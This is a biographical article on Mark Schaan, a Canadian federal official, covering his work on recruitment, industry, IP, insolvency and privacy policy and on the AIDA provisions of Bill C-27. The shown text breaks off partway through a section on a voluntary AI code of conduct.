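# Mark Schaan: a career in Canadian digital, privacy and AI policy

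## Education and first government posts

Mark Schaan is a Canadian federal public servant who has worked on privacy, digital and artificial intelligence policy. Since October 2025 he has been associate deputy minister at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry, innovation and market rules. He supports Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, as he did in his previous post as deputy secretary to the Cabinet for AI at the Privy Council Office.

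### Ranks, appointments and testimony

A minister and a deputy minister lead each Canadian federal department. The minister is a politician, almost always a member of Parliament, who sets the department's direction and answers for it in the House of Commons. The deputy minister is a non-partisan official, not a politician, who runs the department and usually stays on when the government changes. Several layers of executives work below the deputy minister.

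| Rank | Responsibility | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy minister | The whole department, under its minister | The Governor in Council, on the Prime Minister's recommendation |
| Associate deputy minister | A share of the deputy minister's work | The Governor in Council, on the Prime Minister's recommendation |
| Assistant deputy minister | A sector of the department | The deputy minister, with power delegated by the Public Service Commission |
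| Director general | A branch within a sector | The deputy minister or a delegate |
| Director | A directorate within a branch | The deputy minister or a delegate |

"Governor in Council" means the Governor General acting on the advice of Cabinet. In practice, the Prime Minister chooses, with advice from the Clerk of the Privy Council, the head of the public service. For the lower ranks, the law gives the power to appoint to the Public Service Commission, an independent agency, which delegates it to deputy ministers. These appointments must be based on merit and free of political influence, so a minister cannot pick a director general.

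According to ISED's official biography, *Mark Schaan*, the Prime Minister directed Schaan in July 2025 to act as direct deputy-level support to the AI minister, and he was confirmed as associate deputy minister in October. A prime minister would not ordinarily have been involved in filling the posts Schaan held in his first decade in government.

Unlike a department such as ISED, the Privy Council Office (PCO) supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet and coordinates policy that involves several departments. The Clerk heads it. The Logic's *Innovation department’s top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council*, a news briefing on one of Schaan's later moves, calls PCO the public service counterpart to the Prime Minister's Office, where the Prime Minister's political staff work. Because PCO's work spans the whole government, officials often pass through it on their way to senior posts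 elsewhere.

Officials like Schaan also appear before parliamentary committees. They answer to their ministers, who are accountable to Parliament for policy. By convention, officials therefore explain the government's policy, how it would work and the facts behind it, but do not debate whether another policy would be better or disclose confidential advice to the minister. Deputy ministers do answer to committees in their own right on some administrative matters, such as whether the department followed spending rules, but not on the merits of policy.

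The House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), the official transcript of committee proceedings, records that Solomon and Schaan appeared together before the House ethics committee on February 5, 2026, for its study of AI and its regulation. The chair invited Solomon, the minister, to give the opening statement. When Schaan defends a bill or program before a committee, his words are good evidence of the government's position and of how he explained it, but poor evidence of his private views.

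### Waterloo and Oxford

Schaan went to high school in Winnipeg and became a Loran Scholar in 1997. The Loran scholarship, now worth up to $100,000 over four years, is a Canadian undergraduate award for students with a record of leadership and community service. In a University of Waterloo profile of Loran alumni, Schaan recalled that he would have had to pay his own way to study outside his hometown, and that the award let him consider universities elsewhere.

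Schaan earned a BA in political science from the University of Waterloo, in Ontario, in 2002, with peace and conflict studies as a secondary subject. The university's alumni award page, *Mark A. Schaan*, lists him as vice president of education for the students' federation and president of the Ontario Undergraduate Student Alliance, which lobbies the provincial government on behalf of students. Much of that work is policy work, though it involves open advocacy for students, which a public servant has to give up.

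In 2002 he won a Rhodes Scholarship for Manitoba, one of 26 that Loran Scholars have received over 29 years, according to the Loran Scholars Foundation's *Rhodes Scholars*. He earned an MPhil in comparative social policy from Oxford in 2004 and a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) in social policy in 2010, when he had been working for the government for about four years.

Schaan researched how policy develops, specifically Canada's welfare-to-work reforms, which make cash assistance for people with low incomes conditional on looking for a job, training or working. The provinces run welfare with federal funding. Until 1996, conditions on that funding limited how far a province could require work in return for aid. The Canada Health and Social Transfer, a block grant that began that year, removed most of those conditions, and the provinces then redesigned their programs in different ways.

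Waterloo's description suggests that Schaan studied how governments arrived at these reforms more than their effects on people's incomes or job prospects. His published biographies give neither the title of the thesis nor its conclusions, so his findings at Oxford cannot be linked to the positions he later worked on in Ottawa.

The research won two prizes, the Barnett Prize in Social Policy and the Nathalie Des Rosiers Audacity of Imagination Award. According to the Law Commission of Canada's *Nathalie Des Rosiers Audacity of Imagination Award*, the commission ran the award competition with the federal Department of Justice and a federation of humanities and social science scholars. Graduate students proposed papers on law reform, to present in draft at the federation's annual congress.

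### Recruiting policy analysts, 2007 to 2009

Schaan joined the public service in 2006. From 2007 to 2009 he coordinated the Recruitment of Policy Leaders program, which hires people with strong graduate records directly into middle and senior policy jobs. He had probably been hired through the program himself, since an Ivey Business School biography lists his selection for it among his distinctions, though it doesn't give the year.

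The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Recruitment of Policy Leaders Program* traces the program to 2000, when a number of deputy ministers feared that years of cuts had weakened the government's ability to develop policy, and that Canadians with foreign graduate degrees were not coming home. A pilot began in 2001. Small teams led by deputy ministers interviewed candidates, mostly on their own campuses abroad. The program became permanent in 2004, and the Public Service Commission took over its administration. According to the evaluation, in its early years the program looked for Canadians abroad who held major international scholarships such as the Rhodes. Schaan, then at Oxford on a Rhodes, fit that description.

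Applicants need a graduate or professional law degree, a notable scholarship or similar distinction, relevant policy experience and a record of leadership outside their studies. Those who pass the first screening submit a writing sample. A panel that includes a senior executive and two alumni of the program then interviews the best candidates, and reference checks follow. Successful candidates enter an inventory for two years, during which managers across the government can interview them for particular positions and decide what level to offer. In 2017–18, the year for which the evaluators published the fullest breakdown, 1,633 applications led to 190 writing samples, 107 interviews, 27 qualified candidates and 21 hires.

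In 2007–08, at the start of Schaan's time as coordinator, the program had 996 applicants, 51 people in the inventory and 35 hires. The next year applications rose by about half, to 1,485, but the inventory shrank to 39 and hires fell to 33, so the share of applicants hired dropped from roughly one in 28 to one in 45. Both years still had more hires than any year from 2011–12 to 2017–18, when the annual total never exceeded 21 and was as low as eight in 2013–14. The evaluators linked the decline to a wider slowdown in federal recruitment during budget cuts, and noted that some candidates had also turned down offers.

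Of the 34 recruits hired in 2006–07, about 32% had reached the executive ranks by December 2018, compared with roughly 17% of a comparison group of policy staff hired the same year. The advantage shrank in later intakes, and from 2010–11 onward the comparison group did better. Retention over the whole period was 79% for both groups.

None of this measures Schaan's own work. The Public Service Commission administered the program, a deputy minister championed it, and alumni volunteers helped with screening, interviews and mentoring. OECD's *Mark Schaan*, a speaker biography, credits him with "leading on revitalizing the public service through innovative recruitment models", presumably in this job, but gives no details of what he changed. The biographies name no other position he held between 2006 and 2009.

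### Cars and pharmaceuticals at Industry Canada

In 2009 Schaan moved to Industry Canada (renamed ISED in 2015) as a senior project leader in its Automotive and Transportation Industries Branch. He came to help analyse labour, pension and benefit issues in the restructuring of General Motors of Canada.

That work was urgent, as General Motors entered bankruptcy protection in the United States in June 2009. Its Canadian subsidiary stayed out of court but restructured at the same time, with financing from the governments of Canada and Ontario, which received just under 12% of the new parent company. The governments wanted lower labour costs in return for their support, and the Canadian Auto Workers union agreed to concessions that spring. The subsidiary's pension plans also held much less money than they needed to pay the benefits promised to workers and retirees. An analyst on these questions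 had to work out what the company owed, what it could afford to pay, and who would bear any shortfall.

Schaan had nearly finished a doctorate in social policy, so pensions and benefits were a natural way into an industry department. Waterloo describes Schaan as assisting with the analysis, while ministers made the decisions about the financing and its terms.

Waterloo's award page, which mentions his 2010 doctorate, still lists him in the automotive branch. By September 2013, when Lawrence (2013) interviewed him for the magazine *Biotechnology Focus* in *Q&A with Mark Schaan*, he was director of Industry Canada's Pharmaceutical Sector Directorate. The published biographies do not give the date of his promotion or cover the time in between.

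The directorate analysed the life sciences industry and advised the government on how to make it more competitive. This included keeping drug manufacturing and research in Canada, helping small companies, and bringing new products and therapies to market. The directorate belonged to a branch that also dealt with steel, aluminum, machinery, textiles and medical devices, and Schaan told Lawrence that this range helped his staff see which problems the industries had in common. His later posts at the department dealt mostly with laws that apply to every industry, rather than with the needs of a single one.

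When asked whether he was a kind of go-between for government and industry, Schaan replied that a core role of public servants was to give "professional, candid and frank advice to political decision-makers". He said officials needed to talk to companies because they could not give that advice without knowing the industry, down to the technical effects of a particular regulation. His answer fits the convention on testimony, under which officials give frank advice to the minister in private and the public hears the resulting policy.

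### The Innovation Hub at the Privy Council Office

Schaan's next known post was at PCO. An undated author's note in Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine, gives his title as director of operations, business transformation and renewal, with responsibility for the Innovation Hub. The Hub opened in February 2015 and took a new name and mandate in November 2017, so he most likely held the job sometime between those dates. No source gives the month he arrived or left.

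The Hub was a small team that helped departments try new ways of designing policies and services. It followed Blueprint 2020, a plan for modernizing the public service that drew on comments from more than 110,000 public servants. It also had models abroad, such as Denmark's MindLab. According to the Privy Council Office's *Evaluation of the PCO Central Innovation Hub* (2018), the team specialized in behavioural insights (using research on how people behave to improve programs), design based on users' needs, and new sources of data.

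In testimony available on openparliament.ca, PCO official Michelle Doucet told a House of Commons committee why such a team was placed at the centre of government. She said individual departments were already setting up their own innovation hubs, including one at Industry Canada for small and medium-sized businesses. PCO could identify work worth copying in one department and share it with others. Doucet also stressed that the investment was modest.

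The Hub's budget was about $1.8 million a year starting in 2015–16, enough for 8.5 full-time positions. Australia's behavioural economics team, which did only one of the Hub's three kinds of work, had about 27 staff, although the evaluators warned that the organizations were not directly comparable.

Canadians had become less likely to answer government surveys, and in spring 2016 Statistics Canada asked the Hub for help. The Hub designed an experiment that used findings from psychology, behavioural economics and social marketing to try to raise the response rate to one survey, according to the Privy Council Office's *Behavioural insights project* (2017). This project was one of the Hub's early partnerships with departments, 16 of which were under way or complete by late 2017.

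The Hub started more slowly than its staff had expected. They spent much of the first year finding office space, hiring people and persuading departments that the Hub was worth their time. Some departments that were already experimenting resisted it. After the 2015 election brought in a new government, PCO moved the Hub into a secretariat responsible for tracking results and gave it an office closer to senior decision-makers. Its purpose also shifted, because departments turned out to need someone to remove the rules and habits that blocked new approaches more than they needed a central library of tools.

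The evaluators concluded that the Hub had met its short-term goals. That conclusion deserves some caution because PCO was evaluating its own unit and most of the people interviewed were current or former staff. It is also limited evidence of Schaan's own performance. An assistant secretary, a rank above director, originally led the Hub, so Schaan was probably responsible for running it rather than setting its mandate. He then left PCO and returned to the industry department as a director general, where he headed a branch for the first time.

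## Director general for marketplace framework policy, to 2020

Schaan took over the Marketplace Framework Policy Branch, which advised the industry minister on laws that apply to the whole economy. He started between 2015 and November 1, 2016, but no source gives the exact date. Paul Halucha headed the branch from 2012 to 2015, according to a biography published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Schaan appeared as director general at meeting 34 of the House of Commons heritage committee in the 42nd Parliament, which the House of Commons' *CHPC Committee Meeting* (2016) dates to November 1. He therefore ran the Innovation Hub, which opened in February 2015, for at most 21 months.

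The heritage committee was studying the future of Canadian media. In his statement, available on openparliament.ca, Schaan told members that his branch examined how corporate governance, competition and intellectual property contributed to an efficient marketplace and an innovative economy, but he did not mention privacy. The branch had an interest in media ownership because it handled competition policy, while the Competition Bureau enforced competition law.

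### How privacy came to the branch

Another part of the department handled privacy at the time. When the House ethics committee studied PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for the private sector, in spring 2017, the department sent officials from its Digital Policy Branch, including its director general, Krista Campbell, and a director, Charles Taillefer, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

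By September the department had moved the privacy file to Schaan's branch. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #72 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he said the branch had "more recently" received responsibility for PIPEDA and Canada's anti-spam law. Taillefer appeared with him, now as the branch's director of privacy and data protection. Schaan therefore became responsible for privacy law through a reorganization, perhaps a year or more after he took the job. None of his known earlier posts had dealt with it.

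He explained the grouping to the Senate banking committee in November 2018, saying that his branch had custody of all the "laws of general economic application" and tried to make them work consistently with one another. Consistency matters, for example, because a patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly and competition law limits what companies can do with monopolies. Insolvency law overlaps with both. If a patent owner goes into liquidation, the law has to settle whether companies that license the patent can keep using it.

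Including privacy in marketplace framework policy makes sense if privacy law is a market rule like the others. In the department's 2017 statement to the ethics committee, on openparliament.ca, the official then responsible recalled that the government had introduced PIPEDA in 2000 to help electronic commerce grow by building trust in it. People who regard privacy first as a right have less reason to assign responsibility for it to an economic department.

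The branch developed policy, but other bodies applied most of the laws:

| Area | Main bodies outside the branch |
|---|---|
| Competition | The Competition Bureau enforces the law |
| Patents and trademarks | The Canadian Intellectual Property Office administers the rights |
| Copyright | Canadian Heritage shares responsibility for policy; the Copyright Board sets many royalties |
| Insolvency | Courts supervise restructurings |
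| Spam | The telecommunications regulator, the Competition Bureau and the Privacy Commissioner enforce the law |
| Private-sector privacy | The Privacy Commissioner investigates complaints |

A provision of the anti-spam law letting people sue over violations was due to take effect in July 2017, but the government suspended it that June. Schaan told the industry committee that businesses feared lawsuits over rules they found unclear. After the committee reported, representatives of ESPC, an email industry coalition, met Schaan and Taillefer in January 2018. In its slides, the coalition advised members that the government could ignore the committee's recommendations and that the "real decision-makers" were in the department. That was a lobby group's view, but it helps explain why companies sought out a little-known director general.

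### The 2018 intellectual property changes

Schaan told the Senate committee that Canada had strong research but did poorly at turning it into commercial products. Only 9% of small and medium-sized businesses had a formal intellectual property strategy, and only 10% owned any formal intellectual property. Firms that owned some paid higher wages and were more likely to export and grow quickly. Those figures don't show that patents cause growth, since successful firms may have more to protect.

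The government responded with its first national intellectual property strategy, which included $85.3 million over five years for education, advice and other support. The strategy's legal changes were in Bill C-86, a large budget bill, and Schaan explained them to senators.

Some patent owners send businesses vague letters that allege infringement and demand money. A small company may find it cheaper to pay than to hire a lawyer and fight. The bill set minimum requirements for these letters and let recipients seek damages when a letter did not meet them. It also let courts consider what an applicant had said while seeking a patent, so that an owner could not describe an invention one way to the patent office and another way in court. Under the bill, a business already using an invention before someone else patented it could keep using it.

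The bill's trademark provisions targeted squatters, who register names close to existing brands and then demand payment from the brands' owners. The bill let opponents challenge applications made in bad faith, and for the first three years after registration, an owner had to be using a trademark to enforce it. Senator Pamela Wallin asked whether the rules might catch an honest inventor. Schaan replied that bad faith becomes fairly obvious when someone files thousands of applications resembling established brands.

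The bill also created a college to license and discipline patent and trademark agents, who represent clients before the Canadian Intellectual Property Office. The head of that office could do little more than add agents to a register or remove them. Agents also often appealed the office's decisions, which made its head an awkward choice to discipline them.

When Senator Scott Tannas asked whether the college could become a cartel, Schaan pointed to its safeguards. The minister could appoint a majority of the directors. Leaders of professional associations had to wait 12 months before joining the board. The minister could also ask for information such as exam pass rates to check whether the college was keeping newcomers out.

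Intellectual property practitioners were less sure the bill would work as intended. In testimony on openparliament.ca, their institute supported most of the amendments in principle but warned of unintended consequences. It noted that applicants still did not have to show they were using a trademark before registering it. A squatter could therefore still register one, and a legitimate business might have to spend money to remove the registration.

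Parliament had little time to consider such objections, as the government introduced the bill on October 29, 2018, and it became law on December 13. Mondaq's *Bill Introducing Changes to IP Legislation Receives Swift Approval from Parliament* describes the amendments to the bill's intellectual property provisions as very minor.

### Copyright

Bill C-86 also dealt with delays at the Copyright Board, a tribunal that sets royalties for uses such as background music in shopping malls. Organizations that manage copyrights for many creators collect the money. The board's decisions covered almost $500 million a year, but they often came so late that they applied retroactively. Schaan said a business could learn what it owed four years after it was supposed to start paying.

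A Senate committee had called for urgent reform of the Copyright Board in 2016. The department's summer consultation then drew more than 60 submissions from creators, businesses and other users. The new law required earlier applications for royalty rates, made the rates last longer and allowed the government to set deadlines for decisions. It also allowed more copyright organizations and users to negotiate directly. The government raised the board's budget by 30%.

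Meanwhile, the House industry committee was conducting a wider review of the Copyright Act, the first since a major overhaul in 2012. Schaan appeared on February 13, 2018, according to the witness list in the House of Commons' *INDU Committee Report*, and returned near the end of the review.

At the later meeting, Schaan discussed the infringement notices that internet providers had to forward from copyright owners to customers suspected of infringement. Copyright owners used some of these notices to demand money, and recipients could easily believe they had to pay. Schaan told the committee, in remarks published on openparliament.ca, that all parties in the copyright system agreed that change was needed. Under Bill C-86, a notice containing a settlement offer or payment demand no longer met the legal requirements.

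The review produced no legislation before the next election. The industry committee had asked the heritage committee for advice on paying artists, and the two reports came out a few weeks apart, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Oh Canada True Patriot Love for Thy Copyright Act Review* (2019). The industry committee published its report in June 2019, with an election due in October. The copyright changes that Schaan had explained to Parliament had passed as part of the budget bill while the review was still under way.

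### Insolvency and pensions

Schaan had worked on pensions during the General Motors restructuring, and as director general he returned to the question of who bears the loss when an employer fails. If a company's pension fund cannot cover the promised benefits, its workers and retirees have a claim against the company for the shortfall. Up to $2,000 in unpaid wages had special priority, but the shortfall did not, so retirees were unsecured creditors, behind banks and other lenders whose loans were backed by the company's assets.

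Pensioners and unions wanted the shortfall to have "super-priority", meaning payment ahead of most other creditors. Officials from three departments published a consultation paper in 2018 and held about a dozen meetings. They received almost 50 formal submissions and more than 4,400 comments online.

Bill C-97, the government's 2019 budget bill, proposed changes to how insolvencies proceed but did not adopt super-priority. Schaan explained the changes in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #207 for Finance*. Everyone involved would have to act in good faith. Courts could make fewer major decisions at the start, before pensioners could be heard, and would have more power to review payments to executives before an insolvency. The bill also stated that corporate directors could consider the interests of workers and pensioners, and required public companies to hold non-binding shareholder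 votes on executive pay.

Pierre Poilievre, then a Conservative member of the finance committee, asked what this would do for employees whose bankrupt company had left too little in the pension fund. Schaan said it would give pensioners a stronger place in the proceedings, but that most of the changes aimed to prevent such situations. A pension shortfall would remain an unsecured claim.

Investors were worried about a proposal to let courts order creditors to reveal their real economic interests. Schaan explained the reasoning with an example in the Senate of Canada's *Proceedings of the Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Trade and Commerce* (2019). A pensioner who is still owed 20 cents on the dollar sits beside an investor who appears to hold the same claim but may have bought it for one cent. A deal that pays five cents would be a heavy loss for the pensioner and a large profit for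 the investor, and the pensioner might negotiate differently knowing that.

Bond investors said disclosure could make their holdings harder to sell or reduce the value of their claims. Schaan answered that disclosure would happen only by court order and would not reduce anyone's claim or vote. That was a fair reading of the law's text, but disclosure could still affect what buyers would pay for distressed debt.

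He used Air Canada as his example when discussing super-priority. When the airline entered restructuring, he said, its pension shortfall was larger than all its assets. If pensioners had been paid first, other creditors would have received nothing and had little reason to agree to a rescue. The airline survived, along with its jobs and its pension plan. This argument is persuasive when a company can be saved, but it is weaker in a liquidation like that of Sears Canada, which had no continuing business to protect.

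Parliament passed the bill in June 2019. A pensioners' representative later told a House committee that the changes would not have protected Sears retirees (openparliament.ca). In 2023 Parliament adopted the super-priority the government had left out. The law firm Goodmans' analysis, *Bill C-228*, notes that the new insolvency rules would not apply to existing pension plans for four years, but that lenders might begin adjusting sooner.

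### The Digital Charter and PIPEDA

PIPEDA covered nearly all private-sector organizations, except where a province had a substantially similar law. Its ten principles were meant to give people control over their personal information. Companies generally needed consent to collect, use or disclose it, with exceptions for purposes such as journalism and fraud prevention. Amendments passed in 2015 added a duty to report serious data breaches, but in spring 2017 the government was still preparing the regulations needed to bring it into force.

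Enforcement was a particular weakness of the privacy law, because the Privacy Commissioner could not fine companies for misusing personal data. Schaan's branch also advised on the anti-spam law, under which the telecommunications regulator could fine a company up to $10 million for a violation. At the September 2017 hearing, where Schaan appeared with Steven Harroun of the regulator, Harroun said the Privacy Commissioner's office wanted the power to impose penalties too.

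Navdeep Bains, the innovation minister, launched Canada's Digital Charter in a speech on May 21, 2019. Its ten principles covered matters such as internet access, control over data and online hate. Aird & Berlis' *Canada's New Digital Charter and What This Means for PIPEDA* notes that the Charter had no legal force, so the government would have to change existing laws to put it into effect.

The department published its proposals for PIPEDA the same day in a discussion paper, *Strengthening Privacy for the Digital Age*. Mondaq's *Canada's Digital Charter* lists several of them. People would be able to have their data moved from one company to another in a standard format. Companies would have to explain in plain language what people were agreeing to, and could not hide the request for consent in a larger contract. They would also have to be more open about automated decisions and keep data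 only for defined periods. Reynolds, Shah and Koopman (2019), in *Fed's Digital Charter and proposed modernization of PIPEDA*, add that the paper called for stronger enforcement and oversight by the Privacy Commissioner.

Critics objected more to the lack of a bill than to the principles. The Logic's *Breaking down Ottawa's new digital charter* found few specific legal changes and expected no new laws before the October election. CAN-TECH Law's *Federal government unveils "Digital Charter" for trust in the digital age* (2019) called the proposals more of an election platform than an action plan.

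When the Charter launched, Privacy Commissioner Daniel Therrien was consulting on how PIPEDA applied when companies transferred personal data for processing, including across borders. He suspended the consultation two days later. In June he reopened it with questions about how Parliament should change the law, according to Mondaq's *Canada's Digital Charter Triggers Reframing of Consultation on Transborder Personal Data Transfers*. In his annual report that December, Therrien called for legislation that treated privacy as a human right and gave his office power to issue binding orders and impose fines.

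The government had already accepted that PIPEDA needed to change. In its discussion paper, it agreed with several parliamentary reports that the rules should be clear and enforceable. But Bains made the case largely in economic terms, writing in ISED's *Canada's Digital Charter in Action* that innovation was impossible without trust. Detailed answers to the critics came only with the privacy bills of 2020 and 2022.

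Schaan's role in the 2019 proposals is harder to establish than his role in the budget bills, which he explained and defended in public. His branch was responsible for PIPEDA, so its privacy team very likely worked on the discussion paper under his direction. ISED credits him with leading major privacy consultations and reforms over his career but does not mention this one specifically. Bains announced the Charter and was politically responsible for it. The public record does not show which proposals, if any, Schaan originated. In January 2020, eight months after the launch, he became associate assistant deputy minister of the sector that included his branch.

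## Strategy and Innovation Policy Sector, 2020 to 2024

As associate assistant deputy minister, Schaan helped lead the department's Strategy and Innovation Policy Sector (SIPS). According to ISED, SIPS had a key role in the government's microeconomic policy, which concerns the conditions that individual companies and markets face. SIPS worked on marketplace framework laws and was responsible for telecommunications and digital policy. It also promoted trade, coordinated the department's work on the federal budget and ran regional offices that reported on local conditions.

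Francis Bilodeau, previously the government's acting chief information officer, became the sector's senior assistant deputy minister in May 2020. Schaan later took over the job, but no source gives the date. A department briefing page from October 2021 or later still lists Bilodeau in the post, and Schaan held it by September 26, 2023.

Schaan often returned to Parliament to discuss the sector's work. When the Senate banking committee studied Bill C-34, on foreign investment, the chair introduced him as "one of the regulars", according to the Senate of Canada. In May 2024, he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that changes to competition law would give the Competition Bureau longer to look back at "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a promising digital rival to get rid of it. He expected some companies to drop planned mergers right away,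 but thought the longer review period would matter more over time.

Other parts of the department already worked on AI. The Science and Research Sector, for example, led strategies for commercializing Canadian AI research. Schaan's sector took up AI regulation through a privacy bill.

### Bills C-11 and C-27

The government first tried to turn the 2019 PIPEDA proposals into law with Bill C-11, which Navdeep Bains introduced in November 2020. It dealt with privacy and did not regulate AI systems in general. The Privacy Commissioner would have gained the power to issue binding orders, and a new tribunal would have imposed fines, but Therrien, who was still commissioner, called the bill a step back overall. The bill lapsed in August 2021, when the Prime Minister called an election.

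François-Philippe Champagne, Bains's successor, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Its first two parts again proposed a new privacy law and a tribunal. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Champagne later told the industry committee that he saw AI, data and privacy as closely connected.

In April 2024 testimony published on openparliament.ca, Schaan said that his team was responsible for drafting the bill with the Department of Justice and that ministers and Cabinet set its objectives.

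Under the privacy part, the commissioner could order a company to stop collecting or using personal information. The commissioner could also recommend a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher, and the tribunal would decide whether to impose it. Serious offences, such as disobeying an order or retaliating against a whistleblower, carried fines of up to $25 million or 5% of revenue.

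Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal member, asked what would stop a global company from treating such fines as a cost of doing business. Schaan replied that the limit was a share of revenue, not profit, and that the commissioner could cut off a company's use of personal data if the violations continued (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 089*, 2023).

### How AIDA would have worked

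AIDA covered companies that developed AI systems, made them available or managed their operation in international or interprovincial trade. It did not cover federal government institutions. Most of its duties applied only to "high-impact systems", and the bill left the definition of that term to regulations.

A company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased results and check whether the measures it took worked. It would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system and tell the minister if the system caused significant harm or was likely to.

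The industry minister would have enforced these duties, with powers to demand records, require an audit or order a company to stop using a dangerous system. The minister could have delegated this work to an AI and data commissioner, a senior official in the minister's department. The Logic's *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules in bid to assuage industry* put the fines at up to $10 million or 3% of revenue.

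AIDA also created criminal offences. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, warned that an academic could face up to five years in prison over a system that a company commercialized years later. That was unlikely, since the offence of releasing a harmful system required knowledge or recklessness. But the bill did not clearly separate the duties of developers and operators, and the government later agreed to fix that.

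The main rules would have come after the bill passed. Fasken's *A Roadmap for AI Regulation in Canada* (2023) sets out the government's schedule: six months of consultation, a year of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and another three months before the first regulations took effect.

### Consultation before the bill

Critics objected that the government had introduced AIDA without first consulting the public. McCarthy Tétrault's *One Step Closer to AI Regulations in Canada* notes that it had not consulted industry either. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 101* (2023), the journalist Erica Ifill said there were no public records of what the government's AI advisory council had discussed. Another witness, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, cited the Assembly of First Nations and said the government had not consulted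 Indigenous peoples on AIDA, despite its commitment to develop federal laws in consultation with them.

In October 2023, Liberal member Viviane Lapointe asked Schaan whether consultations had continued since the department wrote Bill C-27. He said there had been more than 300 discussions about the bill since June 2022. He also said that an earlier public consultation on data and digital issues had led to the Digital Charter, and that a further one on the PIPEDA proposals had informed Bill C-11 and then Bill C-27.

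This was a good answer for the privacy half of the bill but a weak one for AIDA, because the earlier consultations were mostly about data and privacy, and the 300 discussions took place after AIDA was before Parliament. In May 2024, Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked which companies the minister had consulted beforehand. Simon Kennedy, the deputy minister, replied that the department had consulted extensively on the data-related parts of the bill, and offered to provide more information.

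Andrew Clement, a professor who testified in January 2024, thought the later consultation focused too much on business, according to the University of Toronto Faculty of Information. In remarks on openparliament.ca, one committee member defended the government's approach by noting that some witnesses liked having a framework bill to react to. Asking for reactions to a bill was a reasonable way to improve it, but it came too late for the public to influence whether AIDA should be a framework bill.

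### Undefined terms

Mondaq's *The AIDA Companion Document* explains that a company had to take steps to reduce a system's risks only if the system counted as high-impact. A start-up could not tell from the bill whether the main duties applied to it. Several founders complained to The Logic about the lack of detail. In March 2023 the department published a companion document describing the systems and harms it had in mind, but the document had no legal force.

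Champagne gave the government's main defence before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence, Number 086*, 2023). He argued that PIPEDA had stayed useful for 20 years because it set out principles and left the details to change with technology. He used ChatGPT as an example of how quickly a detailed AI law could become outdated.

The argument works better for technical requirements, which regulators may need to update, than for deciding who has to follow the law. ChatGPT was also an awkward example, because it came out five months after Champagne introduced the bill, and by September 2023 he was proposing an amendment to deal with systems like it.

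The privacy part gave extra protection to minors without defining the term, which left companies without an age to use. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, asked Schaan whose definition would apply, and worried that children's privacy would depend on 13 provincial and territorial rules. Schaan said that provinces set the age of majority and that he expected the committee to keep considering the question.

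By May 2024 the government had proposed a list of high-impact systems, including some that determine what people see online. Perkins asked Kennedy what speech the department wanted to censor. Kennedy passed the question to Schaan, who said the listed systems would be subject to requirements such as transparency and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. He said the concern was that some systems could keep showing Canadians biased information.

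Perkins wanted to know which biases, and Schaan had not named any. Kennedy then gave the example of an algorithm that repeatedly shows young people material encouraging self-harm. That was a clearer case for regulation, but it left open how far the rules might apply to other content.

### A regulator inside the department

The department that would enforce AIDA also promoted the AI industry. Ifill objected that the commissioner would have only the powers the minister chose to delegate. Sam Andrey of The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, called the arrangement worrisome in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He suggested that Parliament appoint the commissioner, and mentioned proposals to give the work to the Privacy Commissioner.

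Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, proposed an AI regulator similar to the Competition Bureau, which enforces the law but also educates the public and has specialized staff. She wanted companies to report to the regulator regularly so that its staff could learn how the industry worked before something went wrong.

Schaan's answers at the September and October 2023 hearings did not address the commissioner's independence. The department argued in its companion document that writing the commissioner's role into law would separate it from the department's other activities and help build expertise. But a separate office would not have made the commissioner independent of the minister.

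The privacy half of the same bill instead relied on an independent commissioner and a separate tribunal. In October 2023 Schaan described the tribunal as a check on what he called extraordinary new powers. The government had an economic reason to want that check, because companies would face much larger penalties. It did not propose a similar separation for AI.

### The government's amendments

Champagne announced eight amendments on September 26, 2023, the first day of the committee's study. Three concerned privacy: recognizing it as a fundamental right, strengthening protection for children, and giving the commissioner more room to settle cases by agreement. The other five concerned AIDA:

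| Subject | Bill as introduced | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact systems | Regulations would define them | A schedule would list classes of systems, such as those used in hiring |
| General-purpose AI | No separate duties | Specific duties for systems such as ChatGPT |
| Developers and operators | No clear division of duties | Separate duties for each |
| AI and data commissioner | Powers delegated by the minister | A clearer role, with power to share information with other regulators |
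| Key definitions | Differences from foreign laws | Closer alignment with the European Union's AI Act and other advanced economies |

Champagne had described the amendments but not provided their text. Members of all the opposition parties objected that witnesses would be commenting on a bill the government already planned to change. According to Walsh's *Minister Champagne Provides Details on Proposed Amendments to Canada's Bill C-27*, the committee ordered more information two days later, and Champagne sent a letter on October 4.

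The dispute continued after the letter. When Schaan and three colleagues appeared before the committee on October 17, they waited while members debated a motion about the missing text for more than an hour. The committee then voted unanimously to demand the wording of the privacy amendments by October 20.

Before that debate, Perkins had asked Schaan how the government would recognize privacy as a fundamental right. Schaan said it would probably add the word "fundamental" to the section setting out the law's purpose. That section also recognized organizations' need to use personal information, and Perkins argued that the right and the need would still carry equal weight. Schaan replied that a company's needs could not come at the expense of the right, but Perkins pointed out that those words would not be in the law.

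Schaan noted that the section also limited companies to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. That was a real limit, but Perkins was right that the text did not put privacy first, as the Privacy Commissioner had wanted it to. Williams later asked why the original bill had not called privacy a fundamental right. Schaan credited the commissioner's feedback for the change and said there had been difficult questions about how far a federal law on commerce could go.

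### The voluntary code and the Global Partnership

While Parliament studied AIDA, the government asked companies to accept some similar commitments voluntarily. On September 27, 2023, in Montreal, Champagne announced a code of conduct for advanced generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content. Three weeks later, Schaan gave the committee the fullest account of the code's origins.

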